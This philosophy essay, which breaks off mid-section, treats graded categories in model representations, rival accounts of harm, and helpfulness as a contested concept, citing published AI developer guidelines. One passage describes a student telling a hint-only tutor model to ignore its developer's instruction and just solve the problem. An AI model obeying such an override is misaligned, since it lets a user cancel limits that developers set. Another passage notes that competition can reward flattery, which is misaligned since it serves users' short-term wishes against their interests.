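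A direction would fit Hampton's account of typicality well. Suppose a probe's total is 8 for a robin and 4 for a penguin. The S-shaped curve turns these totals into scores of 0.9997 and 0.98, so both are almost certainly birds, although the robin's total is twice the penguin's. The total behaves like typicality and the score like membership. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses positions along similar directions to predict the proportion of people who will call an event improbable and the proportion who will call it impossible.

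However, a probe's score needn't be a degree of membership. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained theirs on yes-or-no labels, so a score of 0.6 could mean that someone is mildly ambitious or that it isn't yet clear whether they are ambitious at all. The probe also finds the category the researchers defined, which the model may not use.

A direction also has no end, which seems fine for ambition, since someone can always be more ambitious, but it's hard to imagine anything ten times as birdlike as a robin. Categories like birds may fit better as regions, with typical members near the centre. Xu and colleagues' prototype method produces regions like this by assigning each object to the category with the nearest average. The boundary of a category then depends partly on its neighbours, as it does for games and war. On this picture, an untypical member isn't necessarily a borderline one. A penguin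 can be far from the centre of the bird region without being near any other category, whereas bookends might be close to the boundary between furniture and ornaments.

Or a model might have no direction or region that represents "bird", only many overlapping features such as having wings, singing, laying eggs and living in trees. A robin would activate most of them and a penguin fewer. This is closest to what Wittgenstein described, and to Gaut's cluster of criteria for art. Membership would be graded because a thing can have more or fewer of the features. Later layers could also weight the features differently depending on the question. Wings matter much more if you ask what can fly than if you ask what lays eggs.

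Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that you can't choose in advance which concepts it will find. The features also need checking, because the method can find sensible-looking ones even in a network with random weights.

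These possibilities overlap, since each feature may be a direction, and several directions together can mark out a region. The individual units of a large network, usually called neurons, overlap with them too. One neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Other neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers disagree about how common each kind is. If a model had a neuron that responded only to birds, and more strongly to robins than to penguins, you could read its graded category of birds from that neuron's activation alone. If its neurons each respond to several things, you need a weighted combination of them, which is also a direction. Either way, someone has to choose the cut-off for "bird", as with any network that sorts things into two classes.

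## Harm: rival definitions and the case for giving up on one

Biologists can correct a person or a network that calls a bat a bird, but nobody has that kind of authority over "harm", even though law, medicine and morality all have rules against it. De Villiers-Botha (2018) notes in *Harm* that philosophers have often condemned harm without saying what it is. Several definitions now compete, and all have awkward counterexamples. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that ethics should stop using the concept.

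### Four accounts and five cases

There are four main accounts of what it takes for an event to harm someone:

- Temporal: it leaves them worse off than they were before.
- Counterfactual comparative (counterfactual, for short): they would have been better off if it had not happened.
- Non-comparative: it leaves them in a bad state, whatever they were like before or would have been like otherwise.
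- Causal: it causes them to be in a harmful state.

If *before*, *after* and *otherwise* are levels of well-being, the temporal account requires *after* < *before* and the counterfactual account requires *after* < *otherwise*. The non-comparative account requires *after* < *T*, where *T* is the level below which someone is badly off. The causal account also depends on what caused what, and it needs a definition of a harmful state. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think the most promising version counts a state as harmful if the person would have been better off not being in it.

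Five cases are enough to make the accounts disagree. (Philosophers of harm are fond of Batman.)

- Broken nose: Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose.
- Two attackers: Al breaks Tim's nose. If he hadn't, somebody else would have.
- Golf clubs: Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them.
- Rescue: a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The push breaks her arm but saves her life.
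- Blocked recovery: a boy is recovering from a long illness until his mother gives him a drug that makes his symptoms chronic.

The numbers below are made up. They measure how well the next few months go for the person, where 0 means dead and anything below 50 means badly off.

| Case | Before | After | Otherwise | Usual verdict | Temporal | Counterfactual | Non-comparative | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
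| Broken nose | 80 | 40 | 80 | harm | harm | harm | harm | harm |
| Two attackers | 80 | 40 | 40 | harm | harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| Golf clubs | 60 | 60 | 70 | disputed | no harm | harm | no harm | unclear |
| Rescue | 80 | 40 | 0 | no harm overall | harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| Blocked recovery | 40 | 40 | 80 | harm | no harm | harm | harm | harm |

Blocked recovery is the clearest problem for the temporal account, because the boy is no worse off than he was before the drug. The account also implies harm where there is none. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a patient who keeps getting worse after a treatment, but more slowly than he would have without it. He is worse off than before the treatment, but it was the disease that harmed him, and the treatment helped. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with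 untreated ones, which is close to the comparison used in the counterfactual account.

The counterfactual account fails in the Two attackers case. Tim's nose would have been broken anyway, so the account implies that Al did not harm him. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, considers cases like this fatal to the account. Bradley objects to the account using the Golf clubs case, where it implies that Batman harms Robin merely by failing to benefit him.

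A less obvious problem for the counterfactual account involves four buttons, which would leave Batman with a well-being of 100, 95, 10 and 5. Suppose that if he pressed the 95 button, he would otherwise have pressed the 100 one, and if he pressed the 10 button, he would otherwise have pressed the 5 one. The account then implies that pressing 95 harms him and pressing 10 doesn't. If people have some reason to prefer what doesn't harm them, Batman has a reason to choose 10 over 95, which is absurd.

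In the table, the non-comparative and causal accounts go wrong only on Rescue, and their defenders have a reply. Philosophers distinguish overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery is *pro tanto* harmful because it involves cutting the patient open, but it isn't harmful overall. Likewise, the rescuer could harm the pedestrian in one respect, by breaking her arm, while benefiting her overall.

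Other cases are harder for these accounts. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, imagines a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. The professor is harmed but is not badly off. Rabenberg imagines a magician who replaces someone's lost arm with a mediocre one. The new arm hurts when raised and often falls asleep, so having it is a bad state to be in, but the magician hasn't harmed anyone.

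The causal account gives the right result for the professor, who would have been better off with the lost points. It fails if Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs when he would otherwise have given him an excellent one. The present put Robin in the state of having merely very good clubs, and he would have been better off not being in that state, but it's hard to believe that the present harmed him. Johansson and Risberg also object that not all harm involves causing. Suppose Batman's pain consists in the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres. The firing harms him, although it doesn't *cause* the pain. This example depends on a disputed theory of the mind, so it is weaker than the one about the clubs.

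### Repairing the counterfactual account

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem tries to avoid Bradley's conclusion about the Golf clubs case by looking more carefully at what would otherwise have happened. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Archie's change of mind suggests he was never very likely to hand it over. Even if he hadn't changed his mind at that moment, Jughead might not have got the hat, so Jughead may be no worse off than he would have been.

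Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, agrees about a selfish Archie. But suppose Archie keeps the hat only because a fashion critic mocks it and he worries that Jughead won't like it. He would have handed it over if he had ignored the critic, so the account again implies harm. Hanna accepts this result. He argues that the Joker harms Robin a little by getting Batman to keep the clubs, and that Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too, because it has the same effect. Someone who finds this too strict can count only losses above a certain size as harms, but the problem would return with a large enough gift.

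Hanna also points out that doing nothing may not be an event. If Batman never thinks of giving Robin the $100 in his pocket, there is no event for the account to assess. De Villiers-Botha replies with a case in which Robin is drowning and it doesn't occur to Batman to help. Hanna's defence favours people who never think of others, since it implies that this Batman does no harm, while a slightly kinder Batman who considers helping and decides against it may well do some.

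In Two attackers, Klocksiem and Hanna would say that Al's punch is *pro tanto* harmful but not harmful overall. This is more plausible than it first sounds, because if Tim knew that one of two people was certain to break his nose, he would have little reason to care which of them did it.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross has a case that this reply doesn't fit so well. Bobby Knight, who is in anger management, gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without the anger management, Knight would have dismembered Phil. Say that being choked leaves Phil at 40, while being dismembered would leave him at 5 and being left alone would leave him at 80. The choking then makes Phil 35 points better off than he would otherwise have been. As Bradley says, on this account you can make your violence beneficial by becoming someone who would otherwise have done worse.

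Hanna repairs the account by treating free acts differently from other events. A free act harms someone overall if they would have been better off had the agent not freely done anything of that type. The type depends on the agent's intention. Knight intended to hurt Phil, so we compare Phil's actual 40 with the 80 he would otherwise have had, and find harm. But Knight also intended to restrain himself, and if he hadn't done that, Phil would have been at 5. To avoid saying that the choking both harms and benefits Phil overall, Hanna uses only the more fundamental intention, to hurt Phil.

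This repair gives the right verdict on Knight, but it has serious drawbacks. It assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise, which is controversial. It also makes harm depend on what the agent wanted, even though a boulder can do the same damage without wanting anything. And it doesn't change the verdict on Two attackers, because Al's intentions have no influence on the other attacker.

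Immerman offers a simpler repair, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than doing nothing to them would have. If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil would have been at 80. If Batman had done nothing to Robin, Robin would still have had no clubs. This explains both cases without appealing to intentions, though it doesn't seem to help with Two attackers either. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) notes that Immerman leaves open exactly what doing nothing to someone means. This gap matters because, in one sense, a parent who stops feeding a baby does nothing to it.

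*Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015) defines harm by combining causation with comparison. In the version that Johansson and Risberg discuss, an event rather than some alternative harms someone if it causes one outcome rather than another, and the actual outcome is worse for them. This correctly implies that Al harms Tim by punching him, since Al's punching Tim, rather than nobody's punching him, causes a broken nose rather than an intact one. But Batman's keeping the clubs harms Robin if the alternative is giving them to him, and doesn't if the alternative is never having bought them. We can't use the account to decide whether Batman harms Robin until someone picks the alternative.

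Johansson and Risberg also raise a sillier objection, in which the very good set has one club and the excellent set has two. Giving Robin the very good set rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, zero. If the most likely way for him to own an even number was to get the excellent set, he is worse off owning an odd number, so under the definition the gift harmed him. A defender could presumably exclude outcomes that nobody cares about, such as owning an odd number of clubs, but would then need a rule for which outcomes count.

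### Two less demanding accounts

Unruh thinks much of the trouble comes from confusing whether someone has suffered harm with whether somebody else harmed them. On her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if and only if they are badly off in some way or their well-being is lower than before.

The professor meets the part about lost well-being. Someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, but meets the part about being badly off. Everyone in the table except Robin suffers harm, including the pedestrian in Rescue. That seems right, since she has a broken arm, though whether the rescuer harmed her is a different question.

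The obvious objection is that Unruh has merely joined two accounts with "or", as one might invent the word "flamp" for anything that is a flower or a lamp. She replies that both kinds of harm adversely affect the person's welfare. Even if this is correct, her account answers the easier question of whether someone has suffered harm, and Tim's broken nose was never in doubt. The harder question in Two attackers, Rescue and Golf clubs is what to say about Al, the passer-by and Batman.

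Johansson and Risberg answer that question in almost the same words. On their Negative Influence on Well-Being Account (NIWA), an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. They don't define "adversely affects", but they argue that we understand it well enough from other subjects. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if another event would otherwise have done just as much damage. Likewise, Al's punch adversely affects Tim even though somebody else would otherwise have hit him.

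In the Golf clubs case, they say it is unclear whether Batman's decision adversely affects Robin, just as it is unclear whether it harms him. They consider this a strength of the account. In a way it is, because, as Wittgenstein pointed out, a sharp copy of a blurred picture can be a bad copy.

However, NIWA doesn't help anyone who is unsure about a case. Midgley's complaint about exploitation applies here too, because learning that all cases of harm adversely affect someone's well-being doesn't help us decide about Batman. Johansson and Risberg reply that the account isn't empty, since it conflicts with the counterfactual and causal accounts. They add that "adversely affects" doesn't just mean "harms", since a bad revision can adversely affect a poem but can't harm it. These are fair points, and Johansson and Risberg admit that their account is less informative than its rivals.

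### Harm in a causal model

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the definition precise enough for a computer. They use causal models, in which each event is a variable and equations specify how the variables depend on each other. Leaving out some details, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level *d*.
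- The act, rather than some alternative, causes that outcome rather than a better one.

The two-attackers case needs three variables. *A* is 1 if Al hits Tim, *B* is 1 if the other attacker does, and *N* is 1 if Tim's nose is broken. The other attacker hits Tim exactly when Al doesn't, so *B* = 1 − *A*. The nose breaks if either of them hits, so *N* is the larger of *A* and *B*. Al actually hits Tim, so *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *N* = 1.

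If we change *A* to 0, *B* becomes 1 and *N* stays at 1, so there is no harm on the counterfactual account. But in the test for causation, we can also hold other variables at their actual values. The other attacker never hit Tim, so we can keep *B* at 0. Changing *A* to 0 then makes *N* 0, so Al's punch caused the broken nose. If the default is 80, then 40 is below it, and Al harmed Tim.

In the Golf clubs example, whether Batman harms Robin depends on the default. If the default is 60, where Robin started, Batman does not harm him by keeping the clubs. If Robin had already paid for them, 70 would be a more natural default, and keeping them would harm him. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but somebody has to choose the default, and here the choice depends on what Batman owes Robin.

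Rescue is more difficult. Let *P* be 1 if the passer-by pushes the pedestrian and *C* be 1 if the car hits her, so that *C* = 1 − *P*. The car doesn't hit her, so we can hold *C* at 0 and change *P* to 0. She is then standing unhurt in the road at 80, and the push counts as a harm. Similarly, in one of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's own examples, a self-driving car injures its driver by steering into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash. Adding a condition that the person must end up no better off than without the act would clear the rescuer, but it would also clear Al if the other attacker had been about to kill Tim.

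### Bradley's case for giving up the concept

Bradley starts from seven criteria for a good account of harm, which Rabenberg sets out:

- Extensional adequacy: it finds harm where there clearly is some, and none where there clearly isn't.
- Unity: it explains what all harms have in common.
- Axiological neutrality: it doesn't assume a particular theory of well-being.
- Ontological neutrality: it allows for different sorts of beings, not just healthy adult humans, to do harm and to suffer it.
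- Amorality: it doesn't assume that harming is wrong.
- Prudential importance: harm is something worth caring about when you make decisions about your own life.
- Normative importance: harm is the sort of thing that moral rules could sensibly restrict.

Bradley thinks that the counterfactual account is the best available, but that the Golf clubs and Knight cases show it fails. He concludes that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought was released in burning. He accepts that we have reasons not to do the things we call harmful, but thinks we should state those reasons in other terms. For example, we could say that Al broke Tim's nose, that it hurt, and that Tim is worse off than he was yesterday, without adding that Al harmed him.

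He also suspects that moral views distort our judgments, since people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Johansson and Risberg point out that this should encourage anyone looking for a definition. If some of the judgments that conflict with a definition are really judgments about wrongness, the definition doesn't have to fit them.

They also argue that the failures don't suggest that harm is a jumble. In Golf clubs, the counterfactual account finds too *much* harm, and adding another "or" to a definition can only produce more. This is a good reply to the idea that harm is a list of alternatives, but it doesn't apply to a definition that requires several features at once. In *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, Folland (2025) considers a wider range of reasons for giving up the concept, including the claims that it is defective and that harm is morally insignificant,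 and rejects them all.

An account of harm also may not need to meet all seven criteria. Rabenberg treats them as guidelines and wonders how amorality fits with a strong version of normative importance. De Villiers-Botha doubts that an account can be neutral about well-being, because our views about what makes people's lives go well affect which losses we call harms. If the criteria conflict, no concept could meet them all, so failing to do so would not show a flaw specific to the concept of harm.

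Dropping the word "harm" would also cause practical problems. Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others covers broken noses, theft and poisoning in one sentence. You could replace "harm" with a list, but you would then have to decide what goes on it, including whether the golf clubs case does.

### Several kinds of harm, or one that depends on context

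Pluralists think different facts make different events harmful. Johansson and Risberg lean towards a view like this at the end of their paper. An event may adversely affect someone because it causes something bad, because they would have been better off without it, or because, like the C-fibres, it is part of what the bad thing consists in. They compare this to murder. There are many ways to murder someone, but all are murder because they involve wrongly and intentionally killing a person. The comparison is less helpful than it could be because harm has no equally clear common core.

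Norcross thinks instead that the word "harm" works by comparison with an alternative. An act harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been if the agent had done the *appropriate* alternative, and the context of the conversation determines which alternative that is. If we are wondering why Knight attacked Phil at all, the appropriate alternative is leaving him alone, and the choking harmed him by 40 points. If Knight's therapist is reviewing his progress, the appropriate alternative might be dismembering Phil, in which case the choking benefited Phil by 35 points. It can be true in the first context that the choking harmed Phil and true in the second that it benefited him. According to Norcross, the fundamental moral facts are only that one act leaves someone worse off than another would have.

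In *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025), a defence of the counterfactual account, Eggleston replies that we often need a definite answer to whether an act harmed someone. People who want to avoid harming others need one, as do courts deciding whether to award damages. Eggleston also finds it strange that, if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully call an act a harming one day and truthfully deny that it was one the next. Norcross answers in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that a radically different approach was bound to have some strange implications.

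The strangeness is a weak objection, since any context-dependent word produces sentences like this. Someone who truthfully called a café "nearby" yesterday may have to deny that it is nearby today. The point about courts is stronger. A court could fix the comparison by law, but to do so well it would need a reason for choosing one alternative over another, and that reason can't be that only one measures the "real" harm.

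Johansson and Risberg argue that "harm" doesn't behave like "tall". Someone who is tall among colleagues may not be tall among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is still harmful when we are discussing deaths. This shows that the amount of harm needed doesn't vary with context as the height needed for "tall" does. The argument doesn't affect Norcross's claim that the alternative we compare an event with varies, because a bitten person is worse off than an unbitten one whether or not we are discussing deaths.

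### Harm as a family resemblance concept

The counterexamples have a pattern that Wittgenstein might have recognised. Here are four clear cases of harm:

| Case | Worse off than before | Worse off than otherwise | Badly off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken nose | yes | yes | yes |
| Two attackers | yes | no | yes |
| Blocked recovery | no | yes | yes |
| The professor's IQ | yes | yes | no |

Each feature is missing from one of the cases, but any two cases share at least one feature. This pattern resembles Bambrough's table of five objects, each lacking a different feature.

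This suggests a cluster definition, on which an event harms someone if it brings about a condition that has at least two of the three features. The definition gets all four cases right. It also implies that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs or by giving him the very good set, since Robin's condition has only one of the features each time. The magician does no harm either, because having the new arm is a bad state but better than having no arm. Knight's choking counts as harm, since it leaves Phil both badly off and worse off than before. No account that uses just one of these features does as well.

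It still isn't correct. Suppose a runner has a slight injury, and a rival secretly drugs her so that she never gets back to her best. She isn't badly off or worse off than before, but the rival has harmed her. Her levels might be 60, 60 and 70, exactly like Robin's. It also fails in cases of rescue. If the second attacker would have killed Tim, his levels would be 80, 40 and 0, exactly like the pedestrian's. No rule that uses only these levels can classify one case in each pair as harm and the other as not harm, however it weights or combines them.

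So if harm is a family resemblance concept, its features must include something besides levels of well-being, such as who created the danger or whether someone interfered. Two of Bradley's criteria would then be in doubt. The unity criterion requires a common core, so adopting it assumes that harm isn't a family resemblance concept. And if people treat Al and the rescuer differently because one of them acted wrongly, the concept is less independent of morality than the amorality criterion suggests.

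The failed definitions are only weak evidence for this, though. Philosophers were trying to define knowledge long before Gettier, while most of the work on harm is recent. Zhou's 2026 survey *What Harm Means* still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm. We would expect such disagreement if harm had no common core, but also if nobody had found the core yet, or if the word were ambiguous, depended on context or expressed a confused idea.

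Ambiguity explains some of the disagreement. One person might say the rescuer harmed the pedestrian because the rescue injured her arm, while another might say he didn't because it saved her life. Once they distinguish *pro tanto* from overall harm, they have little left to argue about. But Hanna and Bradley both mean overall harm when they discuss the Golf clubs case, and they still disagree.

Dependence on context better explains Golf clubs and Knight, where the dispute is largely about which comparison to make. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme similarly traces the counterfactual account's problems to its use of one criterion for every act, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Harm can still be a family resemblance concept, since the several overlapping uses of "harm" may be why people switch between comparisons.

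Someone could still find a definition of harm that works. NIWA may even be correct, but it relies on the phrase "adversely affects", which could itself apply to cases linked only by family resemblance.

To show that the concept is confused, Bradley would need a contradiction rather than a list of failures. The closest thing to a contradiction comes from the version of Two attackers in which the other attacker would have killed Tim. It seems plausible that Al harmed Tim overall, that the rescuer didn't harm the pedestrian overall, and that overall harm depends only on how an act affects someone's well-being. These claims can't all be true, because the two acts have the same effects, but you can give up one of them and keep the concept. Hanna would probably say that Al's punch wasn't harmful overall, and that it seems harmful because it was wrong. If a falling branch had broken Tim's nose and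 knocked him out of a murderer's reach, most people would call him lucky, which supports Hanna's view.

Confusion therefore seems the least likely explanation, and context combined with family resemblance the most likely. Everyone can agree that Robin is 10 points worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, and no worse off than before. They disagree about whether to call this harm. For most purposes nobody needs to settle that, but someone writing a rule that requires compensation for harm must, and can do so by stating which comparison the rule uses.

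## Helpfulness: a concept whose users disagree about its standards

People who disagree about whether something was helpful often agree about everything that happened. Suppose a student asks an AI system for a finished essay and gets an outline and some questions instead. One person calls this unhelpful because the student wanted an essay, and another calls it very helpful because the student will learn something. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that disputes like this can go on forever without anyone being confused or unreasonable.

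### The champions

Gallie starts with two disputes about a picture. In the first, people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, but they agree about what "painted in oils" means. In the second, they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, and they may be disagreeing about how to use the phrase "work of art".

To show how the second argument could be reasonable, he invents a sport that resembles skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin, although nobody can bowl with only one of these. There are no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and play never stops, so a team can lose the title at any time. The team with the most supporters are the "effective champions", but everyone else still calls their own team the true champions. The supporters are therefore arguing about what good bowling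 is as well as who is good at it.

Gallie gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict.
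5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides take their use from an exemplar, an original example whose authority they all accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly keeps the achievement alive or improves it.

The first five conditions define the concept. Gallie adds the last two to answer the objection that the supporters are confused and are talking about different things, some about fast bowling and others about straight bowling. If every team learned the game by imitating one great earlier team, which bowled both fast and straight, then they are all trying to do the same thing and disagree about what made that team great. The competition can also be useful. The fast team might never have become so fast if it hadn't been trying to win supporters from the straight one. But Gallie admits that competition could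 ruin the players or divide them into hostile camps, which would make it harder to defend.

Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, social justice and Christianity. Democracy can mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, that any citizen can reach high office, or that citizens take part in politics at every level. Two people can value all three and still disagree about which matters most.

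### Contested, vague and ambiguous words

A vague word leaves a single person unsure whether it applies. People who hesitate over whether bookends are furniture, for example, don't have a standard that they want others to adopt. When people disagree about a contested word, each may be quite sure of their answer, and they disagree because they apply different standards.

An ambiguous word has separate meanings. If two people argue about whether bats have wings, and one of them means baseball bats, the argument ends when they notice the mix-up. The supporters in Gallie's example keep arguing even though they already know what the others mean by good bowling.

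Family resemblance concerns how the members of a category are related, while contestedness concerns how people use the word. "Game" may have no feature common to all its members, but hardly anyone argues for a particular standard of what counts as a game. A contested concept can also have features that all its members share, since the supporters in Gallie's example could all agree that champions need some speed and some accuracy. Art may be both a family resemblance concept and a contested one, and Weitz's argument that it has no definition relies on the same openness as Gallie's fourth condition.

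### Concepts and conceptions

The philosopher John Rawls described a similar disagreement about justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he distinguished the concept of justice from rival conceptions of it. People with opposed views share the concept because they can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when they strike a proper balance between competing claims. They have different conceptions because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

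The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used this distinction to explain instructions. Suppose a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he hasn't thought of. If they showed him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he would admit it. He has given them the concept of fairness and left them to work out the best conception. In Wittgenstein's dice example, the person who asked for a game can settle what they meant by saying so, but the father can't make something fair by saying that he meant to allow it.

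Rawls holds that a short description both sides accept keeps them on the same subject, while Gallie holds that an exemplar does. A short description of helpfulness might be "benefiting someone in a way that properly respects what they want". Most people could accept this, but only because "benefiting" and "properly" do not settle the dispute about the essay.

### Why the disputes last

Väyrynen argues in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* that contestedness has nothing special to do with values. His example is "painful". Suppose that on Monday you have six hours of pain at level 3 out of 10, and on Tuesday one hour at level 9. If you multiply level by hours, Monday is more painful, by 18 to 9. If you think intense pain matters disproportionately and square the level first, Tuesday is more painful, by 81 to 54. Both weightings are coherent, and a new kind of illness might give you a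 reason to change yours. So "painful" meets Gallie's second, third and fourth conditions. Yet Väyrynen argues that evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning, because someone who denies that pain is bad may be wrong without misunderstanding "painful".

If he is right, people would disagree about helpfulness to some extent even if they shared all their moral views, because it has several dimensions and no fixed weights. A doctor asking about pain can easily avoid this problem by saying whether she means the worst moment or the whole day. Such clarification works less well for helpfulness, because a student and a teacher who disagree about the outline each think the other's weighting is a mistake about what the assistant should have done.

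Another explanation is that a contested word has two sets of criteria. The psychologists Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman found this pattern in what they call dual character concepts, such as "scientist". Someone who runs experiments for a living but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people may say she isn't a *true* scientist. In *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen proposes that Gallie's concepts have a similar structure. He doesn't take this as a reason to think that the disputes are unreal.

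"Helpful" seems to fit this pattern. We can naturally say that the finished essay was helpful in a way, because it was what the student asked for, but not truly helpful. This would explain why some arguments about helpfulness are never settled, since each side is using a different set of criteria. It explains less when both sides mean true helpfulness but disagree about what that requires.

### A student asks for an essay

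Suppose the student writes: "Write my 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War. It's due tomorrow." Here are three conceptions of how to help:

- Doing what the person asks. The assistant writes 1,500 words on the causes of the war, at the right level and in the right style. An outline is a failure, however good it is.
- Serving the person's goals. The student presumably wants to pass the course. The assistant might write the essay but point out that it needs the sources from the reading list, and that handing in a machine's work could count as misconduct.
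- Serving the person's longer-term interests. The student will need to be able to build an argument long after this deadline. The assistant offers an outline, asks what the student thinks, and comments on a draft.

Some of this disagreement is only about missing facts. If the message came from a teacher who needed a sample essay to mark in class, writing it would be helpful under all three conceptions. But suppose the student adds, "I know I'd learn more by doing it myself, but I have three other deadlines and I've decided this one matters least." Writing the essay is still helpful under the first conception, and probably under the second too, with a warning about the rules. People who hold the third will disagree among themselves about whether the student is the best judge of their own interests, and more facts about the student might not settle this.

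People can disagree about harm in the same way. Suppose a patient asks for their chance of surviving five years, and it is one in ten. Someone who gives most weight to distress may think that stating the figure harms the patient. Someone who gives more weight to controlling your own life may think a vague, comforting answer does more harm, because the patient can't plan. Both could accept the same account of harm, such as the counterfactual one, and still disagree about what makes a life go well. Harm fails Gallie's first condition because harming someone isn't a valued achievement, but Pennanen notes that several later writers see no reason to exclude unfavourable words.

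### What developers tell their models

Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early definition in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote that a helpful assistant should clearly attempt the task, provided it isn't harmful, and do it concisely and efficiently. It should also ask for details it needs and ideally redirect people whose requests are ill-informed. This definition mostly reflects the first conception, with a little of the second.

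Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, go much further. They deny that helpfulness is "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and tell Anthropic's model, Claude, to pay attention to five things:

- Immediate desires. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from.
- Final goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so it should mention other bugs it notices.
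- Unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language already in use.
- Autonomy, including the right to have a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is worse.
- Wellbeing, including the person's long-term flourishing.

The first, second and last of these roughly match the three conceptions of how to help the student. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to balance them but don't assign weights. They accept the kinds of dependence that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest. It is debatable whether a student's request is such a case, because some people take a course to learn and others to get the qualification. Askell and Carlsmith also object to giving someone a watered-down version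 of a task without telling them, so a model that sends only an outline should at least say that it hasn't written the essay.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives more weight to what the user asks. It describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers. The assistant should consider users' long-term goals but not pursue goals they haven't given it. Like a conscientious employee, it may politely object to a request that goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. A student who insisted would therefore probably get the essay.

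One of OpenAI's examples looks like an exception. A developer sets up the model as an algebra tutor and tells it to give hints instead of solutions. The student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, and the correct response is to keep giving hints. But the reason is that developers' instructions outrank users', and a developer who wanted a homework-solving service could have given the opposite instruction. (OpenAI has revised the document since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a December 2025 update with principles for users aged 13 to 17, and another in August 2026.)

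The companies also differ about how much to leave to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether a capable enough model could work everything out from "be helpful and safe". It argues that the phrase's meaning depends on context and on value judgments, which intelligence alone can't settle, and that people need written rules to debate. In Dworkin's terms, OpenAI doesn't want to give the model only the concept. Askell and Carlsmith are closer to the father in Dworkin's example, since they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules and want Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. But they also impose some absolute limits, and OpenAI leaves many decisions to judgment, so the difference is one of degree.

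### Is helpfulness essentially contested?

Helpfulness clearly meets Gallie's first three conditions. Calling something helpful is usually praise, helpfulness has several parts, and people rank those parts differently. It also seems to be open. People writing about helpful chatbots in 2021 had little need to discuss how many emails an assistant may delete while tidying an inbox, but OpenAI now uses a similar case to explain how much an assistant should do without asking.

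The fifth condition holds for the companies, which discuss the conceptions they reject. It may not hold for a person paid to rate hundreds of responses, who might never learn that other raters use a different standard.

The sixth condition is the most doubtful, because helpfulness has several exemplars. Askell and Carlsmith compare a helpful model to a brilliant friend who has a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge, while OpenAI compares it to a tool and to a conscientious employee. A friend may tell you that you're making a mistake with your life, an employee usually wouldn't, and a tool can't. So people may agree fairly well about what would be helpful in each role, and some of the dispute may be about which role an AI system has. Gallie had the same difficulty with art, which has many separate traditions, but still counted it as essentially contested.

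As for the seventh condition, competition between companies could produce better assistants, but it could also reward flattery. Askell and Carlsmith warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

There is also some evidence that these disputes can be settled. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they have written down the trade-offs precisely enough. However, colleagues who need to agree on how one product behaves may do so without agreeing about what is helpful.

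### How much raters disagree

Developers use people's ratings of responses to train and test their models, so disagreement between raters has practical effects. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Lora Aroyo and colleagues collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a deliberately diverse group of people. In one part of the data, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. *SimBench* (2025) describes the other part, which has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with about 72 answers to each question.

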